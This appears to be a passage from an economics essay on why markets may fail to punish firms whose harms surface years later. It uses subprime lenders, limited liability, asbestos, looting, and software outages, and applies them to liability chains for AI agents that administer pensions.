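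This was market selection, and its final stage was quick. But it started with early defaults, which reached New Century within months because its contracts required it to buy back those loans. Investors bore the losses from later defaults. If the borrowers who defaulted had all made their first few payments and failed only in the third year, New Century would have sold more loans and paid more dividends before anyone stopped it. Because so many lenders closed together, the surviving lenders' customers also had fewer places to refinance, which increased missed payments further.

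### What the executives kept

The people who ran these firms could lose much less than the firms did. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at each of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out between 2000 and 2008. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. Shareholders who had held their stock since 2000 lost most of their money.

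The Bear Stearns team had received more than $300 million in cash bonuses and about $1.1 billion from selling shares and options. The Lehman team had received more than $150 million in bonuses and about $850 million from sales. Neither firm took back any bonuses. At the start of 2000, the two teams' holdings were worth roughly $800 million and $600 million respectively, so both teams made large net gains. They did so even though the head of each bank lost more than $900 million on paper when its shares collapsed.

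At New Century, regional managers' bonuses in 2005 and 2006 did not depend on loan quality, although the board's audit committee had discussed the problem in August 2004. The D&O Diary reported that accounting errors had inflated some executives' 2005 bonuses by at least 300%. At the start of 2007, about three months before it went bankrupt, the firm introduced a scorecard that penalized brokers for early defaults.

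### Did they know?

One reading is that lenders and banks knew the loans were bad and sold them before the losses appeared. Most of the evidence for this concerns New Century. The Orange County Business Journal reported Missal's finding that the firm knew by mid-2004 of a steady and alarming rise in early defaults. Its board members and senior managers told him they had judged a loan's quality by whether they could package and sell it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report found that Patrick Flanagan, who ran New Century's lending subsidiary, cut the budget of an internal loan-review department and complained that it was trying to dictate business practices.

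New Century's managers seem to have been responding to prices more than gambling with the firm's survival when they suddenly moved into interest-only loans in 2004. *Going for broke* (2010), a study of the firm's individual loans, found that it began issuing them on a massive scale to borrowers with high incomes and good credit scores, and that they were riskier than its other loans. That risk is consistent with a gamble, but the managers cut back on these loans when the profits disappointed them.

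The other reading is that most people in the business sincerely believed house prices would keep rising. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by using public records to trace when people in the mortgage securities business bought and sold their own homes. They picked middle managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. For comparison, they also traced two groups with no special knowledge of housing: stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders, and lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate.

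The managers bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones during the boom, especially in southern California, where the bubble was larger. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold homes before 2007, or at least avoided buying more. Bebchuk and colleagues likewise conclude that the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman did not foresee the collapse, because they would otherwise have sold all their shares.

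Cheng and colleagues admit that they could not see the managers' other investments, some of which might have protected the managers against a fall in house prices. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own homes are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. A banker could believe that house prices would rise and still know that a borrower had exaggerated his income. He might think the exaggeration harmless because the borrower could sell the house at a profit.

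So I expect both readings to be partly true of the same people. The evidence from their homes suggests that the industry as a whole did not see a crash coming, but New Century's internal records make it hard to believe that its managers thought they were making good loans.

Market selection has trouble with either motive, because careful lenders look timid until defaults rise. Lenders that knowingly make and sell bad loans earn more than those that refuse to make them, and like Foster and Young's fund manager, they collect their fees before the crash. If lenders are sincerely mistaken, the most optimistic ones approve the most borrowers and grow fastest, and several years of good results seem to prove them right. The motive does affect how well a remedy would work. Delaying executives' bonuses should discourage those who know they are passing on bad loans, but those who sincerely expect prices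 to keep rising will expect to collect the bonuses anyway.

### From the model developer to the pension scheme member

AI agents can reach their users through a similar chain. A developer sells access to its model, a pension firm builds an agent on it, an employer hires the pension firm, and members of the employer's pension scheme rely on the agent. The developer and the pension firm collect fees while the agent is in use, and how much of a late loss they bear depends on their contracts.

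Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the pension firm pays the developer $200,000 a year and charges the employer $2 million a year, and both contracts limit liability to one year's fees. The agent misreads the rule on career breaks, and 1,000 members each receive $100 a month too little for 20 years, a total loss of $24 million. The employer can recover at most $2 million from the pension firm, which can recover at most $200,000 of that from the developer. The developer bears less than 1% of the loss and the pension firm 7.5%. The other $22 million falls on the employer or, if it doesn't have to make up the shortfall, on the members.

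These limits also change which safeguards are worth buying. A $500,000 check that would have prevented the entire loss saves the developer only $200,000 in liability, so the developer would need at least three such customers to justify it on liability alone. The same check would pay for itself if the pension firm bought it, but the firm may not be able to perform it because it can't inspect the inside of another company's model.

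The exact wording of the limit matters more when the lag is long. If the limit is the fees paid in the 12 months before the fault occurred, the employer can still claim $2 million after 15 years, although inflation will have reduced its value. If it is the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim, and the employer changed suppliers long ago, the limit is zero. A 90-day warranty would work like New Century's promise to buy back early defaults. It would cover an agent that paid everyone's wages twice but not one that slowly built up pension errors.

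The pension chain has one advantage over the mortgage chain, which is that the employer knows which firm runs its scheme and deals with it every month. An investor in mortgage securities owned a small claim on thousands of loans from brokers it had never heard of. A large employer could therefore demand that the pension firm pay for every error, however late it surfaces, and the pension firm could ask the same of the developer.

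Such a promise is worth only as much as the firm behind it can pay. New Century had committed in writing to take back defective loans from the investment banks that bought them, but Frankel observes that market participants were slow to ask what would happen if New Century no longer existed.

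## Bankruptcy before the harm comes due

The fifth premise behind market selection is that the firm that caused a loss still exists and can pay for it. When New Century went bankrupt in 2007, its promises to its buyers became worth very little. Pension scheme members could face the same problem if the careless firm has closed by the time they retire, or if it owes them more than it owns. Bankruptcy removes careless firms from the market, but it also limits what their owners can lose, and owners know this when they decide how much to spend on safeguards.

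### What the owners stand to lose

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose the money they put into it, but not their houses or savings. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, recount Henry Manne's argument that large companies with many small shareholders could not exist without this rule. If a single share put everything its owner had at risk, wealthy people would be reluctant to make small investments. They would hold shares in fewer companies and watch each one more closely, and few people would invest in an AI start-up.

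Under this protection, the people a company harms bear the losses it doesn't cover. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes, either because the harm exceeds its assets or because the firm no longer exists. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this changes behavior before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability.

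Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A firm that is indifferent to risk and can lose only *y* minimizes something close to x + p(x)y. If *y* is smaller than *L*, it spends too little. Shavell proves that under strict liability, where a firm must pay whether or not it was at fault, a firm with few enough assets spends nothing on care.

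Suppose the careless pension firm has $50 million in assets and a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $5 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would save society an expected $20 million. It would save the firm only an expected $1 million, because the firm can't lose more than its $50 million, so the firm does better without it.

If the harm comes ten years later and the firm discounts at 10% a year, its saving from the precaution is worth about $400,000 today. Society's saving also falls, to $7.7 million, but still exceeds the cost of the precaution. The firm would need $250 million in assets for the precaution to be in its own interest if the harm were immediate, and about $650 million if the harm were ten years away. Many young firms also expect they may close for other reasons. If the pension firm has a one-in-ten chance of doing so each year, its saving falls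 to about $130,000.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem. At a fair price, insuring the full $1 billion would cost the firm $20 million, and $19 million of that would go toward harm the firm wouldn't have to pay for if it were uninsured. Shavell finds that firms with few assets may sensibly decline to buy this insurance even if they dislike risk.

Courts can strengthen the incentive by holding a firm liable only if it was negligent, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. Suppose the $5 million precaution halves the risk, from 2% to 1%. If the harm is immediate, a strictly liable firm needs $500 million in assets for the precaution to be worth its price. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, it needs $250 million. A firm with $50 million in assets would skip the precaution under either rule.

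*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* argues that debt and dissolution further reduce what owners lose when their firm causes harm. Under American bankruptcy law, secured lenders are paid before accident victims. If the pension firm has borrowed $40 million against its assets, only $10 million is left for the members, and the precaution saves the owners just $200,000. The owners can also close the firm and distribute its assets. State law commonly lets victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after that, and only for the amount those shareholders received. Members who discover an error after fifteen years would usually be too late to sue the former owners.

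### Thinly funded firms can charge less

So far, the pension firm has had small assets only by chance. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that competition pushes firms to become judgment-proof on purpose. In their model, a firm worth more than the worst accident it could cause takes the amount of care that is best for society. A firm worth less takes less care and leaves others to bear part of its accident costs. The smaller firm is therefore cheaper to run, and market selection favors it unless large firms have an offsetting advantage in production or safety.

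Their main evidence comes from oil shipping. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. A Texas trader, Kyle McAlister, offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

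The 1991 figure came only a year after the Act, so part of the increase probably had other causes. Oil companies also had a reason to contract out less. *Liability and organizational choice* points out that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care and so has more accidents, which can cost the company that hired it more than it saves. The study found that the oil industry did contract out less after the spill raised its liability. Both findings can be true, since independent shippers could split their fleets while oil companies gave them less work. But they show that large firms don't always push dangerous work onto small ones, even when the law seems to reward it.

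Economists have also disputed whether judgment-proof firms take too little care. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that a firm at risk of bankruptcy buys safety partly with money it would lose anyway, which makes safety cheaper for the firm and might even lead it to buy too much. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that the owners would pay themselves the spare cash as a dividend rather than leave it in the firm to be lost. In the pension example, the effect is tiny in any case. The firm has only a 2% chance of losing the $5 million anyway, so the discount is worth at most $100,000.

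### Diseases that appear decades later

A long lag gives firms more ways to avoid paying. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies industries in which workers may fall ill many years after exposure to a dangerous substance. The eventual damages are large, so a firm has a strong reason to avoid them and decades in which to do so. One way is to move the hazardous step of production into a separate small company.

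American courts and legislatures widened companies' liability in the early 1970s. If firms responded by moving hazardous work into separate small companies, the number of small companies should have grown faster in dangerous industries than in safe ones. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this by regressing the number of small firms entering each sector between 1967 and 1980 on the hazards workers faced, such as exposure to carcinogens. Small firms entered hazardous industries at a noticeably higher rate. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

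That is a very large effect, and the data don't show why each firm was founded. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the study didn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) offers another explanation, in which every firm can pay its debts in full. If harm grows faster than output, wider liability can raise the cost of an extra unit by more than it raises the average cost. The output at which a firm's average cost is lowest then falls, so existing firms produce less and new ones enter to serve the remaining customers. An influx of small firms therefore doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding liability.

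*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compares spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for polluters rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, and after adjusting for this, the paper finds that it made spills less severe. So on average, the threat of having to pay makes firms more careful. But the results also suggested that riskier production had moved to small firms, which the law could reach less easily. The abstract of another version says that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

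Alberini and Austin also describe an extreme case. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed over production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The plant discharged Kepone into Virginia's James River, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed a fine of $3.8 million. Life Sciences was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

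### A court ruling that shielded parent companies

One study comes closer to an experiment, because a court changed the rules for some companies but not others. Superfund, the American law on toxic sites, makes a site's "owner or operator" pay to clean it up, but doesn't specify when that includes the polluter's parent company. Until 1998, federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Other courts required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to defraud creditors. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that parents nationwide must pay only if they have abused the corporate form or have themselves run the polluting site.

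Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the toxic waste that plants reported to the EPA between 1994 and 2003 to compare regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with regions where little changed. In a later summary, they estimated that ground pollution rose 5% to 9% over five years at plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the comparison plants. The affected plants took about 15% to 17% fewer measures to prevent pollution during production, while their output didn't increase. Plants without a parent company showed no such effect, which makes a local economic cause less likely.

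The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where the cost of a cleanup would be most likely to exceed the subsidiary's assets. It was also concentrated among parents with financial troubles, which probably needed cash sooner than they expected a cleanup. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, since shares of the most affected parents rose about 1% more than expected around the time of the oral arguments.

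The increase of 5% to 9% is modest because regulators, neighbors and customers could still object to pollution. But it is good evidence that companies adjust their precautions to how much of a late loss they expect to bear. A large company that wants to sell pension administration by AI agents could put the business into a subsidiary with $50 million in assets and make the same calculation as the small firm.

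### Johns-Manville and the asbestos claims

Many of the uncompensated victims that defenders of limited liability sometimes ask about worked with asbestos. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person inhales the fibers. An insulation worker who handled asbestos in a wartime shipyard might have fallen ill in the 1970s, long after the manufacturer had spent or paid out its profits from selling it.

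Johns-Manville was the largest American producer of asbestos. Letters from the 1930s, which came to light in lawsuits, showed that industry executives already knew of the danger and preferred to keep it quiet. Workers' compensation laws generally stopped employees from suing their own employers, so they sued the manufacturers, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an insulation worker's claim against several of them. The number of lawsuits then grew quickly.

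On August 26, 1982, Manville, the parent company of Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy with about 16,500 asbestos lawsuits pending. It was still profitable and had a net worth of about $1.1 billion, but it expected tens of thousands more claims, at a cost of roughly $2 billion. No company of its size had used bankruptcy this way. The filing halted the lawsuits, and victims waited until 1988 for a new trust to take over their claims.

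The trust received insurance money, bonds, a share of future profits and most of the company's stock. It paid claims in full at first and ran short of cash within about two years. After a reorganization in 1995 it paid 10% of each claim's agreed value, and it cut this to 5% in 2001. Paying only part of each claim left some money for people who had not yet fallen ill, whereas ordinary lawsuits would have paid the early claimants first.

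Johns-Manville survived by leaving the asbestos business and continuing to make insulation and roofing, and Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001 for about $2 billion. Its survival helped the victims, because the trust owned most of the shares. Market selection eventually punished the shareholders of 1982, who lost most of their stake, but not those who had sold their shares or collected dividends during the decades when asbestos was profitable. It also could not direct customers to a more careful asbestos producer, since many of Johns-Manville's competitors went bankrupt over the same disease.

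### Looting

Johns-Manville's owners would have preferred the claims never to arrive. It is more troubling when owners plan for their business to fail. George Akerlof and Paul Romer described this in 1993 as looting, which they defined as "bankruptcy for profit" (quoted in Swanson and Mason, *Long Tail Risks and Endogenous Liabilities*, 1998). The owners take out as much money as they can now, even if this leaves the firm with debts far greater than its assets.

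Akerlof and Romer's best-known example was the American savings and loan industry, whose banks took deposits and made home loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many of these banks held old mortgages that earned less than their depositors now demanded. They were insolvent, but regulators relaxed the rules on reserves and supervision instead of closing the banks. Swanson and Mason put the eventual losses to society at $140 billion.

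Suppose an insolvent savings bank lends $100 million to a property developer. It collects a $5 million fee upfront and lends the developer enough extra money to pay three years of interest. The loan looks excellent until the fourth year, and the owners pay themselves dividends from its apparent profit. When the developer defaults, the bank fails, and the government's deposit insurance fund covers the loss. The scheme resembles the hedge fund in Foster and Young's paper, except that the owners need only a delay before anyone can tell that the loan is bad, rather than luck.

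Insolvent banks that stayed open also hurt sound ones. Deposit insurance let savers ignore a bank's condition and choose the one that paid the most interest. Suppose a sound bank has $1 billion in deposits, pays 6% on them and earns 8% on its loans. That leaves $20 million to cover running costs of $12 million. If an insolvent rival offers savers 7%, the sound bank can match the offer and lose $2 million a year, or refuse and lose deposits. The insolvent bank can offer 7% because its owners have nothing left to lose. A similar price war drove the careful pension firm out of business, but the problem lasts longer when a rival can stay open after running out of its own money. A careless AI company that investors keep funding through its losses could put similar pressure on careful competitors.

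*Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) models when owners would close a firm before a late loss arrives. Suppose the pension firm's owners learn that there is a 40% chance of a ruinous claim in a few years. They could sell its assets now for $50 million. If they carry on, the business is worth $70 million without the claim and nothing with it, which averages $42 million, so they sell. They would carry on if the business were worth more than about $83 million without the claim.

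Whether companies stay in business therefore depends on how much value they would destroy by closing. A respected brand name is a good safeguard because it is worth little outside the business that built it. Swanson and Mason contrast this with the companies that ran toxic waste dumps before the 1980s. Many owned little more than the land or a lease on it. They collected fees for years and dissolved before any leak appeared, leaving an estimated 10,000 abandoned sites.

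Mark Roe, a law professor, doubted that companies run by professional managers would often close early to avoid claims. This objection is fair for a large company, whose managers would lose their jobs, but weaker for a start-up whose founders own most of the shares. A small AI agent company that rents its computing power and builds on another firm's model may have few assets to sell and may lose little by closing.

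### Too much debt for a regulator to collect

Regulators who step in before such a firm disappears can face the same problem as its victims, because they can't collect more in fines than the firm is worth. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes firms with cleanup obligations so large that regulators avoid enforcing the law against them, because taxpayers would inherit the cleanup if enforcement bankrupted the firm.

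Macey and colleagues' main example is Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 oil and gas wells in the United States when they collected their data. Its wells produced an average of 711 barrels of oil equivalent each, compared with 103,645 for those of the 25 largest producers. About 23,000 of Diversified's wells produced no gas between 2021 and 2023. Macey and colleagues estimate that plugging all the company's wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, while its revenue in 2023 was $1.05 billion. In 2021, Pennsylvania's regulator agreed that Diversified would plug 50 abandoned wells a year in the state. At that pace, plugging its existing wells there would take about 740 years.

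Roughly a quarter of Diversified's wells came from major producers such as Chevron and EQT, which sold it large portfolios of aging wells. These producers could have paid for the cleanup, but they passed the obligation to a company that probably cannot. Macey and colleagues infer the regulators' motive from their behavior, and regulators might have other reasons for moving slowly, such as a staff shortage.

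In West Virginia, a single company, Indemnity National, guarantees about 70% of the state's coal mine cleanup bonds. When a large mine operator laid off its workforce in 2020, the state chose not to claim on the bonds because it concluded that doing so would probably make Indemnity National insolvent. A guarantee is therefore a weak safeguard if the same firm guarantees most of an industry.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. Suppose a firm administers pensions for two million people, and a regulator discovers that the firm's agent has been miscalculating them for years. A penalty large enough to match the harm would close the firm, and the monthly payments would stop. The regulator may well accept a slow program of corrections instead, in which case the firm would stay in business because the harm was so large.

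### Small and large AI firms

The pension example shows how much an AI firm's size matters. The risk is again a 2% chance of $1 billion in harm, which a $5 million precaution would remove.

| Firm | Assets at risk | Expected saving if the harm is immediate | Expected saving if the harm is ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $5 million | $0.1 million | $0.04 million |
| Mid-sized deployer | $400 million | $8 million | $3.1 million |
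| Large deployer | $2 billion | $20 million | $7.7 million |

The start-up never buys the precaution and the large deployer always does, so the lag changes only the decision of the mid-sized deployer, which would buy protection against immediate harm but not against harm ten years away. Fear of liability gives the start-up almost no reason to take care, but it may still do so if customers insist on it or if a law requires it to insure against damage it could not pay for itself. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* reports that Texas has required this of oil drillers since 2001.

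This table supports a common argument for trusting large AI companies. A frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its value depends heavily on its reputation and on profits it hopes to earn for decades, so its owners could lose far more than any precaution costs. If its model made a thousand pension firms fail, customers would remember which company built it. A large developer also has more engineers to find faults than a smaller company does, and it can spread the cost of a safeguard over millions of users.

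The argument is probably right for harms of ordinary size, but it fails when the harm exceeds even the largest firm's worth. For example, a developer worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm would create $50 billion in expected harm, but its owners' expected loss would be only $5 billion. They would refuse a $10 billion precaution that removed the risk, although it would save society five times its cost. If the harm were ten years away, their expected loss would be worth $1.9 billion today. The developer is in the same position as Shavell's person with $30,000, except that its assets cover an even smaller share of the harm it could cause.

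Victims could not collect the $500 billion either. Most of a developer's valuation is expected future profit, and a disaster would wipe out much of it. Fear of that loss could still make the owners careful, but little would be left to compensate victims.

A high valuation also restrains only people who still own shares when the harm appears. The executive teams of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had each taken out more than a billion dollars before their banks collapsed. Founders and employees of private AI companies can often sell part of their holdings years before a late failure could surface. Larcker, Tayan and Baker observe in *Environmental Spinoffs* that managers who allow pollution have probably retired by the time anyone detects it. They cite a DuPont case study which concluded that polluting was profitable for shareholders even after the company paid for the damage, because the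 payments came so much later.

Large companies can sometimes shed the liability itself, though courts may return it to them. The oil company Kerr-McGee separated its chemicals business, Tronox, in 2005 and 2006 and left it with the cleanup costs of other, closed Kerr-McGee operations. Tronox reserved $239 million for environmental liabilities in its listing documents. One group of investors had offered $1.2 billion for the business without those liabilities but only $300 million with them, implying that they would cost $900 million more than the reserve.

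Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge later found that Kerr-McGee had intended to hinder its creditors, and the case settled for $5.15 billion. By then Kerr-McGee belonged to another oil company, Anadarko, whose shareholders bore the cost. Kerr-McGee's chief executive had received almost $200 million from the sale to Anadarko about eight years before the settlement.

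## Software outages: who is blamed and whether customers leave

Making Kerr-McGee's new owner pay for the old company's pollution took years of litigation. Customers can act faster because they can stop buying without going to court. The sixth premise behind market selection is that customers identify the cause of a failure and leave. Losing every client could cost the careless pension firm more than any court award, but the clients have to know whom to blame and be able to afford to switch.

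### Why a high price can keep a firm honest

Economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made a good argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that fear of losing customers can be enough to make a firm deliver good quality, even if buyers can't check it in advance and no court will enforce it. This works only if the firm charges more than its costs, because otherwise it loses no profit when customers leave. Buyers who understand this will pay extra and distrust anyone who offers good quality too cheaply, so competition doesn't remove the premium. Rivals compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a brand name.

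Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that a new firm must sell good work at the price of poor work until buyers learn the difference. The premium it charges later is its return on that early loss. In his model, buyers learn after one period, and the premium equals the interest rate times what the firm would save by cutting quality.

A longer lag raises the premium. Suppose an honest firm earns *m* a year above its costs. A dishonest one charges the same price but skips safeguards that cost *s* a year, so it earns m + s until its customers find out after *L* years and all leave. At an interest rate *r*, the honest firm's profits are worth m/r today and the dishonest firm's are worth (m + s)(1 − e^(−rL))/r. Honesty pays only if

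m ≥ s(e^(rL) − 1).

With an interest rate of 10%, and checks that cost the pension firm $100,000 a year per client, the premiums are:

| Lag | Premium needed | For the pension firm, per client and year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11s | $11,000 |
| 5 years | 0.65s | $65,000 |
| 10 years | 1.72s | $172,000 |
| 15 years | 3.48s | $348,000 |

An employer that pays $2 million a year would hardly notice an extra $11,000. With a fifteen-year lag, a checked service would cost it $448,000 a year more than one that openly skips the checks: $100,000 for the checks and $348,000 for the profit that keeps the firm honest. If the checks are worth only $300,000 a year to the employer, it will sensibly buy the unchecked service, although it would have paid for the checked one if errors surfaced within a year.

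If the firm's business grows by 5% a year, the ten-year premium falls to 0.65s, because more of its profits lie in the future. This may be the best reason to expect care from an AI developer that plans to grow for decades. A firm with a 10% chance of closing each year for some other reason needs a premium of 6.4s.

The formula also assumes that every customer leaves. If only a share *q* of them leave and the rest keep paying the premium, the firm needs a premium of (s/q)(e^(rL) − 1). When one customer in ten leaves, the premium has to be ten times as high as when they all do.

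Buyers may not treat a low price as a warning, either. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a marketplace where AI agents bid for work and could skip a round of bidding to improve their skills. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut one another and trained less. They also trained less when paid a flat fee than when their pay depended on the quality of their work. When agents had equal reputations, the platform's scoring rule always favored the lower bid, so no agent could earn trust by charging more. Human buyers can be more suspicious of low bids, but many companies choose suppliers by a similar formula.

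### CrowdStrike: clear blame, few departures

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software that monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which then could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the loss.

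The cause was easy to find because machines with the update crashed within minutes, while machines without it kept working. CrowdStrike soon explained that the update relied on 21 inputs but its software supplied only 20. The mismatch dated from February, but earlier updates had not used the missing input. Releasing the update to a few customers first would have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike only started doing this for updates of this kind after the outage.

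CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks but recovered by early 2025. Customers mostly stayed. The company's gross retention rate, the share of recurring revenue that comes from customers who have not left over the past year, stayed at about 97%, within half a percentage point of its earlier level. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $3.86 billion at the end of July 2024 to $4.92 billion in October 2025.

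The outage did slow CrowdStrike's growth. The company gave affected customers extra products. Its existing customers were spending 19% more than a year earlier in January 2024, but only 12% more in January 2025. Some of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway. Even if all seven percentage points count as lost business, *q* is only 0.07, and the premium needed to keep a firm honest is about 14 times what it would be if every customer left.

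This probably understates the threat CrowdStrike faced. Its customers stayed with a company that had admitted the fault within hours and changed its procedures. More of them might have left if it had denied the fault or crashed their computers again in August.

Clear blame also didn't mean that CrowdStrike paid for all the losses. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already written that its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of the losses Delta claimed. They also blamed Delta's own systems for its slow recovery, since other airlines were flying normally much sooner. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. If Delta proves them, it could recover more than the cap allows.

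### What it costs to leave

CrowdStrike's customers could have bought similar software from Microsoft or SentinelOne. But to switch, a company with 50,000 computers would have had to replace the software on each one, retrain its security staff and perhaps pay for two subscriptions at once. Such switching costs tend to be high by the time a late failure appears.

Suppose it costs an employer $50,000 to move each year of pension records to a new firm. Leaving would cost $50,000 after one year and $750,000 after fifteen. At an interest rate of 10%, $750,000 is equivalent to paying $75,000 a year forever, so after fifteen years the employer should move only if the new firm is worth over $75,000 a year more to it than the current one. Pensions already miscalculated shouldn't affect the decision, because moving won't correct them.

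The employer therefore has to judge how likely the firm is to fail again. If the old firm has found the error and hired people to check its records, it may now be safer than a rival that hasn't had its first scandal. It can make sense for each customer to stay, even if all of them would be better off had the firm expected them to leave. Klein and Leffler's threat of lost business works best when customers see a failure as evidence of bad habits.

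Switching costs also let a firm charge its existing customers more. The firm can keep much of this extra revenue after a failure because those customers can't easily leave, so it has less effect on the firm's conduct than the premium that keeps firms honest. Customers who haven't chosen a supplier yet are freer to punish one for failing, and in a young industry such as AI agents they may account for most of the future business. CrowdStrike's continued growth suggests that many of them will forgive a single failure.

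### November 2026: several outages and many suspects

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft, American air traffic control, several banks and other organizations. Officials had no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attacker had caused them, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

Microsoft's case was the simplest. Many Microsoft 365 users could not reach their email for almost 24 hours. In its report eight days later, Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in the Windows version running its email gateways. EconoTimes dates the software to July, so the defect did no visible harm for about four months. Then planned maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service moved to the same gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination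 normal, but the extra load made the defective servers stop responding. At worst, more than 80% of them were down.

Microsoft offered business customers credits of 25%, 50% or 100%, depending on how long their service was down. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft May Give Business Customers Money For 36-Hour Outage*, customers have to apply by December 31 and can use the credits only against future bills. A customer that leaves gets little from the offer. Lawyers in Ontario filed a proposed class action seeking compensation for lost business. They say the damage in Canada could exceed C$100 million (Percival, 2026, *Microsoft Hit With Lawsuit in Canada Over Global Outage*), but no judge has yet certified the case.

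Blame for the air traffic failure is harder to assign. On the afternoon of November 13, controllers at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights began losing radar and communications signals intermittently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures for almost five hours. Funk (2026), in *FAA leader to face Congress*, calls it the longest ground stop since September 11, 2001. It disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

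L3Harris, the contractor that has run the FAA's telecommunications network since 2002, was replacing old equipment in Arkansas that day. On November 30 the company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fiber. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had pointed to a new router from Juniper, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns.

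*L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that HPE disagreed, saying the device was not a router, had worked exactly as configured, and was not the product for which L3Harris had requested a software change. The old routers came from Cisco, which would not comment. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that there had been a bad installation and a bad configuration. He also described a design flaw that nobody noticed until three elements combined. The government said that 68 similar devices had caused no problems, but by the rule of three that record only rules out a failure chance above about 4%.

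An airline passenger can do little with this information, because her airline did not choose L3Harris and every other airline uses the same air traffic control. Only the FAA could change contractor, and it has no easy alternatives, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). L3Harris already has a contract to upgrade the network, worth $1.7 billion, that could grow to $3.5 billion.

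The consequences so far have been more political than commercial. ch-aviation's *US seeks probe into FAA contractor over ground stop* reports that Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's performance and contract compliance. L3Harris and the FAA suspended installation of the Juniper devices on November 17, so the supplier that denied responsibility was the first to have its sales interrupted. Duffy also nearly doubled his request for air traffic funding, to $50 billion.

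### When an outage is a sign of care

The explanations for the banks' outages were partly compatible but identified different causes. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed transactions. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages the same week, and the National Security Agency (NSA) said that planned maintenance had affected some of its internal systems. Goldstein (2026) notes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the organizations' own accounts of that week's failures all describe routine work on live systems.

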